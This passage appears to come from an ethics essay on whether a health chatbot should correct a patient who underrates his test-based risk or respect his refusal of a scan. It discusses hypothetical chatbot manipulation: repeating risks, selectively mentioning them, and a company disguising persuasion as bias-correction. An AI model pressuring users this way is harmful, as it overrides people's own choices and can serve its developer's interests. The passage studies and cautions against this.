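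Part of the answer is to separate a patient's belief about his risk from his decision about a scan. If a laboratory result shows that his risk is 10% but he thinks it is 3%, he is mistaken by his own standards, since he accepts the same laboratory's results when he likes them. Pointing this out gives him information he can use whatever his preferences are. If he knows that the risk is 10% and still declines the scan, there is no mistake left to correct, and a chatbot that keeps arguing is trying to override his preferences.

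Helping him and using his bias against him are not always easy to separate. Repeating the risk after he has understood it puts pressure on him, even though the risk is real, and so does choosing which risks to mention. Silence can also influence him, since a chatbot that detects the double standard and says nothing leaves him to decide using a figure it has assessed as wrong.

A doctor who misjudges a patient in this way affects one person, but a chatbot that regularly makes the same mistake may affect millions. Its developer also decides which conclusions users are said to be avoiding. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give more influence to the companies that control it, since they can choose which positions their models argue for. A company that believed its users were biased against its products could describe its advertising as helping them overcome motivated reasoning.

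The chatbot could first ask the man whether he wants to hear where he seems to be judging this result more harshly than the last one. This respects his choice and takes him very little effort. But he may refuse for the same reason he dismissed the result, and if the chatbot accepts his refusal, he will sometimes go on believing that the risk is 3%.
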